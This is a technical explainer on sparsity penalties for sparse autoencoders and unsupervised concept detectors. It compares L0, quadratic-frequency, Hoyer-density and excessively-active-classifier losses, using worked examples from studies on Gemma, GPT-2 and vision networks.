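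On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs and better than Gated SAEs at the same L0. JumpReLU SAEs also had few dead latents without an auxiliary loss. Gated SAEs trained with their original loss had about 40% dead latents at one layer, even with periodic resetting of dead latents.

### Aiming for a target L0

The weight λ sets L0 only indirectly, so reaching a particular L0 can mean training several SAEs with different weights. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained JumpReLU SAEs with a quadratic penalty around a target, L0*:

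λ(‖f‖₀ / L0* − 1)²

This penalty raises the thresholds when L0 is above the target and lowers them when L0 is below it. Lowering them encourages more firings, whether or not they are correct. The trained SAEs had L0 values close to their targets, which helps only if the targets are right, and they reconstructed about as well as SAEs trained with the ordinary L0 penalty.

The formula applies to each input separately, which has a side effect. If the number of active latents has mean m and variance v across inputs, the average penalty is

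λ((m / L0* − 1)² + v / L0*²)

The second term penalises variation in how many detectors fire on each input. TopK limits this variation more strictly by giving every input the same budget. With a target of 50, a standard deviation of 25 adds as much to the penalty as an average that misses the target by 25.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used a quadratic penalty for *Gemma Scope 2*, a large public collection of SAEs and related models for Gemma 3. Their version is

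λ(2 / L0*)(‖f‖₀ − L0*)²

The factor 2/L0* is meant to make the gradient at twice the target roughly match that of the ordinary L0 penalty. But the formula as printed gives a gradient of 4λ per active latent there instead of λ. A factor of 1/(2L0*) would give λ.

### Why L0 ignores the spread of firing rates

L0 equals the sum of the latents' firing rates, and this shows what an L0 penalty leaves uncontrolled. For a batch of N inputs and M latents, where latent i has firing rate ν_i,

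(1/N) Σ_n ‖f(x_n)‖₀ = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_i 1[f_i(x_n) > 0] = Σ_i ν_i = M × (average firing rate)

Smith and colleagues point out that the penalty is proportional to the latents' mean firing rate and does not depend on how widely the rates vary. Raising any latent's firing rate by one percentage point adds 0.01λ to the penalty, whether the latent was active on half of all tokens or almost none.

The three dictionaries below each have 131,072 latents and the same L0 penalty.

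| Latents that fire on every token | Average firing rate of the others | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053% | 70 |
| 20 | 0.038% | 70 |
| 70 | 0% | 70 |

In the last case, 70 latents fire constantly and all the rest are dead. TopK and BatchTopK also allow this, since they fix the total number of firings in a batch without limiting any one latent's share. The quadratic target doesn't limit an individual latent's firing rate either, because it depends only on how many latents are active on each input.

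The reconstruction loss then determines how the firings are distributed. If a direction varies strongly on almost every input, a latent along it can reduce the error by more than λ almost every time it fires. At the extreme, a TopK SAE could learn the K directions that explain the most variance and use them on every input. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. At K = 512, the SAEs had many latents that fired frequently, and these were noticeably harder to interpret.

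The L1 penalty averaged over a batch is Σ ν_i m_i, where ν_i is the fraction of inputs on which latent i fires and m_i is its average activation when it fires. A latent that fires constantly therefore adds little to the L1 penalty if its activations are weak and a lot if they are strong. An L0 penalty is the same in both cases.

### Evidence from trained autoencoders

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Cunningham and Conerly counted the frequently firing latents in several SAEs. They presented the results as preliminary.

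| SAE | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, K = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard (L1) | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The TopK SAE with K = 20 had more latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens than the Gated SAE did, despite its lower L0. With K = 100, dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, and most of these seemed uninterpretable. Cunningham and Conerly found no such problem at low K and recommended training sparser SAEs.

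In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues made a larger comparison on Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs had about as many of these latents as TopK SAEs, or fewer. These latents were less interpretable in JumpReLU SAEs, though the difference was smaller in sparser SAEs.

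Even in the worst cases, fewer than 0.06% of latents, or at most about 78 per dictionary, had an activation frequency above 10%. But 75 such latents would add at least 7.5 to L0, and a random sample can easily miss them. Human raters in the same study found latents from all three types of SAE similarly interpretable, but they saw only 270 latents from TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. At a rate of 0.06%, a sample of that size would contain an average of about 0.16 very frequent latents.

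Later work supports the link between frequent firing and low interpretability scores, but the size of the link seems to vary. Smith and colleagues saw the same link in 2025, and their frequency-weighted scores seemed to favour Gated SAEs at low L0. McDougall and colleagues found frequent latents only slightly less interpretable in SAEs for Gemma 3 1B. They had also penalised high firing rates separately, and the aggressive form of this penalty left no latents with firing rates above 10%.

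The advantage of Gated SAEs also depends on the frequency threshold. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted latents active on over 1% of tokens instead of 10%, Gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at higher L0. Their advantage at the 10% threshold may come from the L1 penalty on their gates, which discourages frequent, strong activity.

The firing-rate histograms in *Jumping Ahead* show that, at an L0 of about 70, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had a small cluster of latents that fired very often. Gated SAEs lacked this cluster but had an additional group of latents active on between 1% and 10% of tokens. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gated SAEs may split a very frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. If so, fewer latents would fire on more than 10% of tokens, but the number of false firings might not fall.

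## Losses that limit how often each detector fires

An L0 penalty cannot stop a few detectors from firing on almost every token, because it depends only on the average firing rate. To prevent this, a loss has to measure how often each detector fires across many inputs, not just how many detectors fire on each input.

### A target for average activation

Losses of this kind are older than SAEs for language models. Ng (2011), in *Sparse autoencoder*, a set of lecture notes, gives every hidden unit the same target. The units are sigmoids, so their activations lie between 0 and 1. Over m training examples, unit j has the average activation

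ρ̂_j = (1/m) Σ a_j(x_i)

and training should keep this close to a small number ρ, such as 0.05. The penalty added to the reconstruction loss is

β Σ_j [ρ log(ρ/ρ̂_j) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂_j))]

where β sets its weight. The expression in brackets is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here the distributions are those of two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities ρ and ρ̂_j. The divergence is zero when the two are equal and grows without limit as ρ̂_j approaches 0 or 1. With ρ = 0.05 and natural logarithms, it has these values:

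| Average activation | Penalty for the unit (with β = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.148 |
| 0.01 | 0.041 |
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.2 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 |

The loss also penalizes units that fire too rarely, which discourages dead units. But a unit may fire rarely because its concept is rare. If the concept occurs in one input in a thousand, a perfect detector has an average activation of 0.001 and receives a higher penalty than a unit averaging 0.2. Training can reduce that penalty only by making the detector more active on inputs without the concept.

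Average activation also differs from the firing rate, because a few strong activations and many weak ones can have the same average. If a unit counts as firing when its activation exceeds 0.5, a target average of 0.05 limits its firing rate to 10%, since firing more often would push the average above the target. If any activation above zero counts as firing, the target doesn't limit the rate, because a ReLU latent with small enough activations could fire on every input and still meet it.

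Ng also shows how the penalty changes the training update. For every input, it adds the same amount to the unit's error signal,

β(−ρ/ρ̂_j + (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂_j))

which training then multiplies by the slope of the sigmoid, a(1 − a). The slope is 0.25 at an activation of 0.5 but only about 0.05 at 0.95. If a unit is too active on average, the penalty thus mostly lowers its undecided activations and has little effect on those already close to 1. Whether the concept is present makes no difference.

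The penalty's correction for any single example depends on ρ̂_j, detector j's average activation over the whole training set, so ρ̂_j has to be computed first. If the activations don't fit in memory, Ng runs the training set through the network twice, first to compute the averages and then the updates. Later methods avoid the extra pass by estimating average activity from the current batch or recent ones.

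In the notes' demonstration, an autoencoder with 100 hidden units learned from 10-by-10-pixel patches of natural images. Its hidden units learned to detect edges at different positions and angles. These detectors are sensible, but the demonstration is visual and doesn't measure how selective they are.

### Fixed quotas

A fixed quota on how often each unit fires can replace the penalty. Winner-take-all autoencoders with lifetime sparsity apply TopK to each unit's activations across a training batch, keeping the top few per cent and setting the rest to zero. Without this limit, image filters could contribute to every training image.

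Only the activations that survive receive a gradient from the reconstruction loss. Every unit has some surviving activations in every batch, so no unit stops learning the way latents in a TopK SAE can.

The difficulty is that one quota has to suit every concept. Suppose the quota is 5% of a batch of 1,000 inputs, and a detector ranks every input with its concept above every input without it. If all 50 of the activations it keeps are above zero, its performance depends entirely on how common the concept is:

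| Inputs with the concept | Correct firings out of 50 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20% | 100% |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 400 | 50 | 100% | 12.5% |

The detector's direction is equally good in all three cases, but the quota causes over-activation when the concept is rare and makes the detector miss most true instances when the concept is common.

Feature Choice SAEs apply quotas to language models by letting each latent be active on at most m tokens of a batch, while the number of latents active on any one token can vary. With M latents and N tokens per batch, the average L0 is at most Mm/N. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, a batch of 4,096 tokens and an average L0 of 70, m is about 2.2. At that batch size, the quota is too coarse to distinguish a latent that should fire once in 5,000 tokens from one that should fire once in 50,000. Larger batches would help.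 Different quotas for different latents would also help, though someone would have to choose them.

Which firings a quota keeps also depends on the other inputs in the batch. If a batch contains several articles about chess, a chess latent will exceed its quota and lose true firings. In the next batch, it may fill the same quota with noise. For use on single inputs, the quota must be replaced by a fixed threshold or an ordinary ReLU, neither of which guarantees that the firing rate stays at its training level.

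### The quadratic-frequency penalty

Smith and colleagues wanted to penalize latents that fire very often without pushing the others towards a common rate. They used JumpReLU SAEs, whose straight-through estimator can train the thresholds on L0 and on other functions of the firing rates.

Their penalty keeps the ordinary L0 term and adds a second term proportional to the mean squared firing rate. A frequency scale, ν₀, sets the point at which the penalty on a latent changes from roughly linear in its firing rate to roughly quadratic. If the two terms are equal at that point, the penalty is

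λ Σ_i ν_i(1 + ν_i/ν₀)

where ν_i is the firing rate of latent i in the current batch.

Take ν₀ = 0.1 and two latents with firing rates of 0.19 and 0.01. Leaving out the factor λ, they cost

0.19 × (1 + 1.9) + 0.01 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.551 + 0.011 = 0.562

Two latents that each fire at a rate of 0.10 incur a total penalty of 2 × 0.10 × (1 + 1) = 0.400. Both pairs add 0.20 to L0, so an L0 penalty is the same for both.

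The difference is much larger for a whole dictionary. These are the three dictionaries that the L0 penalty could not tell apart, each with 131,072 latents:

| Latents that fire on every token | Average firing rate of the others | L0 penalty (÷ λ) | Quadratic-frequency penalty (÷ λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053% | 70 | 70.4 |
| 20 | 0.038% | 70 | 270 |
| 70 | 0% | 70 | 770 |

(The last column assumes that the other latents all fire at the same rate.) The second term adds almost nothing when all the latents fire rarely, so the pressure on most of the dictionary barely changes.

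Raising a single latent's firing rate by one percentage point now adds about 0.01λ(1 + 2ν_i/ν₀) to the loss instead of 0.01λ. A firing by a latent that is active on half of all tokens therefore adds 11 times as much to the loss as a firing by a very rare one.

With perpendicular decoder directions, the best threshold rises from √λ under an L0 penalty to √(λ(1 + 2ν_i/ν₀)) under this one. If λ = 0.1 and ν₀ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.32 for a very rare latent, 0.55 for one that fires on 10% of tokens and 1.05 for one that fires on half of them. Raising a latent's threshold lowers its firing rate, which in turn lowers the penalty, until the threshold and firing rate settle.

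The penalty removes the weakest firings of the most frequent latents. This improves precision if those firings come from interference, but if the concept really is present in 40% of inputs, the penalty removes correct firings on its weaker instances. It does not correct a latent that fires on only one token in a thousand but is usually wrong. Like the L0 penalty, it trains only the thresholds, not the directions.

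### Why squaring the rate is not enough

A simpler penalty would use only the squared rates and would need no scale ν₀. Smith and colleagues rejected it because it is too lenient towards rare latents. For M latents with an average firing rate ν̄,

Σ_i ν_i² = M(ν̄² + variance of the rates)

If the average firing rate stays fixed, the only way to lower this penalty is to make the rates more equal. The resulting dictionary would have few latents with high or low rates.

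The next table compares how much an extra firing adds to the loss, in multiples of λ, with ν₀ = 0.1. The squared penalty in the table is only the second term of the quadratic-frequency penalty.

| Current firing rate | L0 | Squared only | Quadratic-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 11 |

With only the squared term, a latent active on 0.01% of tokens would incur almost no penalty for each firing. At λ = 0.1, its best threshold would be about 0.014, low enough to let through most positive interference, and its firing rate would rise until the penalty per firing became large. The penalty would then fix over-activation in common latents but cause it in rare ones. The linear term prevents this by keeping the penalty for every firing at or above λ.

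### The test on Gemma 2

Smith and colleagues used instruction data to train SAEs with about 131,000 latents from scratch on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the instruction-tuned version of the model. They tried two values of the frequency scale, aiming to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens, and compared the results with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

As intended, the cluster of very frequent latents largely disappeared from the firing-rate histograms, and the rest of the distribution kept its shape, particularly with one of the two scales. Reconstruction was slightly worse than for standard JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0, which was to be expected because training no longer optimised L0 alone. The new SAEs still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

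Interpretability is harder to judge. The test was a variant of simulation in which the judge estimated only a latent's highest activation in each passage. The score was the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values.

On unweighted scores, Gated and TopK SAEs did only slightly better than both kinds of JumpReLU SAE at a given sparsity. When scores were weighted by frequency, SAEs trained with the new penalty tended to beat those trained with the standard JumpReLU loss, though apparently not Gated SAEs at low L0.

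With the new penalty, weighted scores unexpectedly began to rise again beyond a certain L0, whereas they kept falling for the other types of SAE. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation and did not investigate further. They also found that, at every level of sparsity, these SAEs still had some latents that were both frequent and interpretable. This is encouraging because a penalty on frequency alone could have removed them along with the other frequent latents.

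The study therefore shows that a loss can control the upper end of the histogram while making reconstruction only modestly worse. It is weaker evidence of better selectivity, because it covered one layer of one model and auto-interpretability scores are only indirectly related to precision.

### Splitting and other doubts

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the penalty was an improvement. One worry was that training might split frequent latents into rarer ones, as they suspected of Gated SAEs. Such a split does lower the penalty. With ν₀ = 0.1, one latent active on 40% of tokens adds 0.4 × (1 + 4) = 2.0 to the penalty. Four latents that each take a quarter of its firings add a total of 4 × 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.8, which is 60% less, even though the dictionary as a whole fires on the same tokens.

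The improvement in weighted scores is somewhat reassuring, since splitting a meaningless latent does not in itself raise them. But the parts might be easier to describe than the whole even if the model does not represent them separately. In that case, the scores would improve even though the explanation of the model got worse.

It is also unclear whether a loss should suppress frequently firing latents at all. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* and a related workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many of these latents are real features. Smith and colleagues say that some may be legitimate and others faulty, in which case a loss would need to distinguish them by something other than frequency. They had also not tested the new SAEs on practical tasks such as steering a model or building probes.

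A commenter on the post raised a more theoretical objection. The usual sparsity loss is related to description length, the amount of information needed to record the activations, but the commenter saw no such justification for the new penalty and asked why the spread of firing rates should matter at all.

The description length for the earlier example strengthens the objection. Suppose two latents fire independently, and we record only which of them are active on each token. This takes an average of 0.78 bits per token if their rates are 0.19 and 0.01, but 0.94 bits if both rates are 0.10. The quadratic-frequency penalty favours the equal rates, even though they are less simple by this measure.

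Someone replied in the same discussion that an ad hoc training loss is acceptable as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. Machine learning has many successful examples of such losses. The commenter accepted this, but doubted that auto-interpretability scores are such an evaluation. The doubt is reasonable because those scores are unstable for individual latents and a test can easily miss false firings. A comparison against labelled concepts would address the doubt better than a theoretical justification would.

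### The secondary term in Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind used a version of the penalty later in 2025 for Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues kept the quadratic penalty around a target L0 as the main sparsity term and added a separate penalty on high-frequency latents. The main term acts on the rows of the activation matrix, which correspond to tokens, and the added term acts on the columns, which correspond to latents.

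The secondary term can use the straight-through estimator for L0 to get a gradient for a latent's firing rate, because that rate is the latent's average contribution to L0 over a batch. McDougall and colleagues trained with batches of 4,096 tokens. A latent that fires on 10% of tokens has about 410 firings in such a batch, with a standard deviation of about 19, so the estimate is good at the high rates the penalty targets. A batch gives almost no information about the rate of a latent that should fire once in 100,000 tokens, but a penalty on high rates doesn't require a precise estimate of such low ones.

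When the original quadratic-frequency penalty removes firings, L0 can fall. In Gemma Scope 2, which combines the two terms, the main term pulls L0 back up if it drops below the target, so other firings have to replace the lost ones. These may come from latents for concepts that the SAE had been missing, or from lower thresholds that admit more interference, and the histogram looks much the same in both cases.

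An aggressive version of this term left no latents active on more than 10% of tokens, measured over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens. The test covered SAEs at several depths in Gemma 3 models of different sizes. This extends the earlier result from one layer to many and shows that the method works alongside Matryoshka training, a combination Smith and colleagues had not tried.

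If no latent can fire on more than 10% of tokens, an SAE with an L0 of 100 needs at least 1,000 latents. It also has to divide anything present on most tokens, such as information about position, among several latents or leave it out of the reconstruction. The technical paper gives no formula for the secondary term and doesn't compare SAEs trained with and without it, so its effect on reconstruction and selectivity is unknown.

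### Smooth estimates of the firing rate

Farrell (2024), in *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, had already built a loss around firing rates a year earlier. It also measures each latent across inputs, but without a straight-through estimator. A smooth function takes the place of the count:

s_i = (1/N) Σ_n a_i(x_n)/(a_i(x_n) + ε)

Here a_i(x_n) is the activation of latent i on token n, and N is the number of tokens in the batch. Each term is 0 when the latent is inactive and approaches 1 as its activation grows. With ε = 0.2, an activation of 0.2 counts as half a firing and an activation of 2 as about 0.9. The gradient pushes an activation of 0.02 towards zero 100 times as hard as it pushes an activation of 2, whereas an L1 penalty pushes both equally. Penalizing small activations more strongly makes sense if they are mostly interference.

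The full loss is

L = reconstruction loss + λ₀ Σ_i s_i + λ_min Σ_i ReLU(log₁₀ s_min − log₁₀ s_i)

The second term approximates L0, so it doesn't control the spread of the firing rates. The third term penalizes latents that fire too rarely. It is zero for any latent with a firing rate above s_min, which Farrell set to one token in 100,000, and increases by one for every factor of ten below that. A batch of 4,096 tokens is too small to measure such a low rate, so the loss uses an average rate over recent training steps and takes its gradient from the current batch.

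Farrell trained five SAEs on an early layer of GPT-2 small and compared them with a public SAE trained with an L1 penalty. Three of the new SAEs had both a lower L0 and a lower error than the public one. The table shows three of the five.

| SAE | L0 | Mean squared error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 reference | 14.6 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
| New loss, λ₀ = 0.00003 | 19.3 | 0.00070 | 79 |
| New loss, λ₀ = 0.00005 | 13.8 | 0.00078 | 94 |
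| New loss, λ₀ = 0.00009 | 9.3 | 0.00093 | 218 |

The floor accounts for much of the gain. Without it, many latents died and the error was much larger. But the new loss did not prevent over-activation. One of the SAEs had seven latents that fired on more than 20% of tokens, while the reference had none. These seven seemed reasonably interpretable on a quick inspection. Some tracked a token's position, one responded to short prepositions, and another fired shortly after line breaks. When Farrell replaced the smooth count with tanh(a), these frequent latents did not appear, but L0 and reconstruction were worse.

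Farrell also tried penalizing each latent's firing rate s_i when it exceeds a ceiling s_max, using the loss Σ_i ReLU(log₁₀ s_i − log₁₀ s_max). This worked to some extent, but no better than the main loss, perhaps partly because of the logarithm. It makes the penalty for an extra firing proportional to 1/s_i, so the loss pushes down a latent that is active on every token only a tenth as hard as one active on 10% of tokens. The quadratic-frequency penalty instead pushes harder on latents that fire more often.

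At high learning rates, a floor on firing frequency sometimes overcorrected latents that had become too rare, making them fire very often.

### Hoyer density

Latents can also have no clear boundary between firing and not firing. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, study latents of the form

f_j(x) = (l_j·x)(r_j·x)

where l_j and r_j are two learned directions. The product can be negative and is rarely exactly zero, so counting activations above zero would not be useful. The penalty instead measures how evenly a latent's activity is spread over inputs. Let f_j be the list of its activations on the n tokens of a batch. Its Hoyer density is

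(‖f_j‖₁/‖f_j‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

in which ‖f_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖f_j‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares. (The paper prints the number of latents in place of n, although it computes the density for each latent across a batch.) The density is 0 if the latent is active on a single token and 1 if it is equally strong on all of them. The loss adds up the densities of all latents and multiplies the sum by a weight.

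Dooms and Gauderis apply the formula to each latent across inputs because they want each latent to respond sharply without dying out. Applying it to all the latents on one token would measure per-input sparsity instead. Doubling or halving a latent's activations leaves the ratio unchanged, so unlike an L1 penalty, this penalty doesn't shrink activations or reward a latent for fading towards zero.

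For a latent that fires with equal strength on a share ν of a large batch and is otherwise silent, the density is approximately √ν. This allows a comparison with the other penalties, again leaving out their weights and using ν₀ = 0.1:

| Firing rates | L0 | Quadratic-frequency | Hoyer density (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% and 1% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 10% and 10% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
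| One latent at 40% | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.63 |
| Four latents at 10% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.26 |

Like description length, Hoyer density is lower for the unequal pair. It also doubles when one latent splits into four, so it does not reward splitting a frequent latent into rarer ones. Its drawback is that it penalises extra firings least in the latents that fire most often. An extra firing adds ten times as much to the loss for a latent active on 1% of tokens as for one active on all of them. Two losses that both act on columns can therefore have opposite effects on the most frequent latents.

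## The excessively active classifier loss in concept discovery

An SAE's reconstruction loss keeps its latents informative even when a penalty limits how often they fire. One line of work on vision networks uses no reconstruction loss. It learns hundreds of linear detectors at once, without labels, mainly from losses on the pattern of firing across detectors and image patches. That pattern would be perfectly sparse but useless if one detector fired on every patch and the others never fired, so the method sets a minimum and a maximum for how often each detector fires.

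### Finding concepts through sparse firing

*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) starts from the observation that only a few of the labels people might use apply to any one image patch. A patch from a picture of a red car, for example, is "car" but not "plane" or "sky", and "red" but not "white". Detectors that matched human concepts would therefore fire sparsely. The method searches for directions and thresholds that make firing sparse, in the hope that they match concepts. They may not, since detectors that match no concept can also fire sparsely.

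The vision network itself stays frozen. Researchers run unlabelled images through it, record the activations at one layer and train only the detectors. For a patch with activation vector x, the output of detector i is

y_i = σ((w_i·x − b_i) / M_i)

where M_i controls how gradually the output rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold. Network Dissection names the detectors after training.

The sparsity loss is an entropy. It depends on each detector's share of the total output on a patch, q_i = y_i / Σ y_j:

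L_s = −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

averaged over patches. The entropy is 0 if one detector accounts for all the output and log₂ k if k detectors share it equally. Because only the shares matter, the entropy is also 0 when the single active detector barely responds. The maximum activation loss corrects this:

L_ma = −Σ q_i log₂ y_i

It equals the entropy minus log₂ Σ y_j, so it falls as the total output rises if each detector's share of that output stays fixed. With three detectors, the two losses behave as follows.

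| Outputs on a patch | Entropy | Maximum activation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.51 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.58 | 1 |

Both losses are zero only when exactly one detector fires, at full strength. This condition is stricter than the observation behind the method, because a patch of a red car should activate both "car" and "red".

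Training could also push outputs towards 0 and 1 by shrinking M_i until a score barely above the threshold gave an output near 1. The maximum margin loss, the average of 1/M_i, penalizes small values of M_i. With M_i = 0.2, a score has to exceed the threshold by 0.44 to give an output of 0.9. Training then has to place the threshold in a gap between groups of patches to keep outputs near 0 or 1.

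### How one detector can claim every patch

Suppose one detector has such a low threshold that it outputs 1 on every patch, while the others have such high thresholds that they always output 0. The entropy loss and the maximum activation loss are then both zero on every patch, which is the lowest possible value, yet the outputs contain no information about the images.

The 2023 method made this less likely by keeping all directions perpendicular, standardising each detector's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, and using one threshold for all detectors. Scores that average zero cannot all exceed a positive threshold, so no detector could fire on every patch if the threshold was positive. With a negative threshold, every detector would fire on at least one patch. A less extreme imbalance was still possible, because skewed scores can put most patches above the threshold for one detector and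 below it for another.

In 2025, Doumanoglou and colleagues removed these constraints and gave each detector its own threshold and margin. This let the detectors detect concepts whose directions are not perpendicular, but they no longer had a shared threshold to protect against collapse. The same paper introduced the ceiling.

### The floor

The floor was already part of the 2023 method. The inactive classifier loss penalises detectors that claim too few patches:

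L_ic = average over detectors of ReLU(ν − mean of y_i^γ) / ν

The mean runs over all patches, and ν is the minimum share of patches each detector should activate on. The exponent γ is greater than 1, so that intermediate outputs count for little. With γ = 2.5, an output of 0.95 counts as 0.88, but an output of 0.5 counts as only 0.18. The loss is 0 for a detector above the minimum and 1 for a detector that outputs 0 on every patch.

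In its simplest form, the loss divides a total share τ of patches equally among the detectors. With τ = 0.7 and 512 detectors, each must account for about 0.14%.

Detectors can still collapse when they all meet the floor and the average entropy is almost perfect. Suppose one detector fires on every patch, and the other 511 all fire on the same 0.14% of patches. Every detector meets the floor, and the maximum activation loss is zero. The patches where all 512 fire have an entropy of 9 bits each, but they are so rare that the average is about 0.012 bits.

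### The ceiling

The excessively active classifier loss penalises such a detector directly:

L_eac,i = ReLU(mean of y_i^γ − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the largest share of patches a detector can fire on without penalty. Doumanoglou and colleagues take the idea for this parameter from the KL penalty in Ng's lecture notes, where ρ is a target for every unit. In their loss it is a ceiling, so it has no effect on detectors below it. Detectors for rare and common concepts can fire at different rates without penalty, as long as those rates stay between the floor and this ceiling.

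Dividing by 1 − ρ makes the loss run from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.1, three detectors would have these losses:

| Detector | Mean of y^γ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.333 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.056 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 |

The sigmoid makes the loss smooth, so it needs no straight-through estimator. For a detector above the ceiling, the gradient that lowers its score on a patch is proportional to γy^γ(1 − y), where y is the detector's output. With γ = 2, this expression is 0.30 at an output of two-thirds, 0.09 at 0.95 and 0.005 at 0.05. Like the KL penalty, the loss therefore mostly removes moderately confident firings, whether or not they are correct.

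The exponent also loosens the ceiling. With γ = 2, an output just above 0.5 counts as only about a quarter of a firing. If a patch belongs to a detector whenever the output exceeds 0.5, then 40% of patches could belong to a detector with outputs barely above that level, even under a ceiling of 10%. The maximum activation loss partly counteracts this by pushing the outputs of active detectors towards 1.

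Doumanoglou and colleagues set ceilings much lower than 10% in their experiments. A detector could activate on 400 to 50,000 patches for ResNet18 and VGG16, 520 to 65,000 for EfficientNet and Inception-v3, and 920 to 75,000 for ResNet50. Broden, the concept dataset for ResNet18, has about 63,000 images. If the network divides each image into 7 × 7 patches, as it does at its usual image size, the dataset has about 3.1 million patches, so the floor is about 0.013% of them and the ceiling about 1.6%. A batch of 4,096 images would contain about 200,000 patches, so even the floor would correspond to 26 patches per batch, enough for a rough estimate.

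A ceiling this low can split a common concept across several detectors. If grass covered 8% of patches, a detector that fired at full strength could detect at most about a fifth of the grass without a penalty, and the rest would need other detectors. The 2025 study chose its limits from statistics of the concept datasets. For a new collection of images, researchers would have to guess how common the most common concept is.

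### Making the worst offender count most

A plain average over detectors would make the ceiling too weak. In the collapsed arrangement with 512 detectors, one detector has a loss of 1 and the others have a loss of 0, so the average is only 0.002. Doumanoglou and colleagues instead combine the losses with what they call self-weighted reduction:

R = Σ ζ_k^(ν+1) / Σ ζ_k^ν

where ζ_k is the loss of detector k, and ν is now an exponent of at least 1, unrelated to the floor. This is a weighted average in which each loss is weighted by a power of itself. For detectors A, B and C, with an exponent of 1, it gives

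(0.333² + 0.056²) / (0.333 + 0.056) = 0.29

compared with a plain mean of 0.13. With an exponent of 2 it gives 0.33, almost the maximum. Detectors below the ceiling drop out completely, so adding 500 of them would not change the result. In the collapsed arrangement, R is 1.

The formula has an odd side effect while A is far above the ceiling, which is that training slightly pushes B to become more active too. If B's mean rose from 0.15 to 0.20, its own loss would double to 0.111, but R would fall from 0.29 to 0.28. With an exponent of 1, this happens to any classifier above the ceiling whose loss is less than half of R. The effect should be temporary, because training will push B's activity down once A's loss has fallen far enough.

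Focal sparsity uses the same function across detectors on one patch. It replaces the plain average of the entropies with a weighted one:

L_fs = Σ θ_p L_s,p / Σ θ_p, with θ_p = 1 − R(q_p)^μ

If k detectors are equally active on a patch p, R(q_p) is 1/k. With μ = 1, the weight θ_p is 0 for one active detector, 0.5 for two and 0.75 for four. Suppose 90 of 100 patches have one active detector each and the other ten have four. The average entropy is 0.2 bits, but focal sparsity is 2 bits because it gives zero weight to the 90 patches with one active detector. In the collapsed arrangement, focal sparsity is 9 bits. Focal sparsity thus penalizes patches with too many active detectors, while the ceiling penalizes detectors that are active on too many patches.

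### Targets instead of weights

These losses conflict. For example, a wide margin makes outputs less decisive, and the floor forces detectors to fire where the entropy loss would keep them inactive. The 2023 method added the losses together with fixed weights: 2 for entropy, 5 each for maximum activation and the floor, and 0.5 for the margin. Intuition and some trial runs guided the choice. Such weights control the result only indirectly. If exceeding the ceiling by some amount lowered the other losses by half that amount, and the excess had a weight of 0.3, exceeding the ceiling would reduce the total loss.

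The 2025 method instead gives most losses a target value and minimises the rest subject to those targets. It uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty based on how far each loss exceeds its target. The penalty's weight grows as long as the excess persists. In the example, the weight would keep growing until exceeding the ceiling no longer lowered the total loss, including the penalty.

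| Loss | Target | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive classifier | 0 | No detector is below the floor |
| Excessively active classifier | 0 | No detector is above the ceiling |
| Maximum activation | 0.8 | A detector that fires alone typically has an output of at least 0.57 |
| Maximum margin | 5 or 6 | M is about 0.2 or 0.17, if equal for all detectors |
| Filter-signal orthogonality | 0.01 | Each reading direction is almost perpendicular to the writing directions of other concepts |

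These targets are easier to interpret than weights, but training may not reach them. For example, the orthogonality loss settled at about 0.02 instead of its target of 0.01.

The excessively active classifier loss is meant to reduce interference between concepts. On artificial data with three concepts, the detectors separated the concepts perfectly with or without the loss, but adding it cut the error in their estimates of concept strength from 0.31 to 0.06. In real networks, the loss usually made the detectors slightly less interpretable. The worst case was Inception-v3 with 2,048 detectors, where average precision across detectors fell from 0.85 to 0.75 and recall fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

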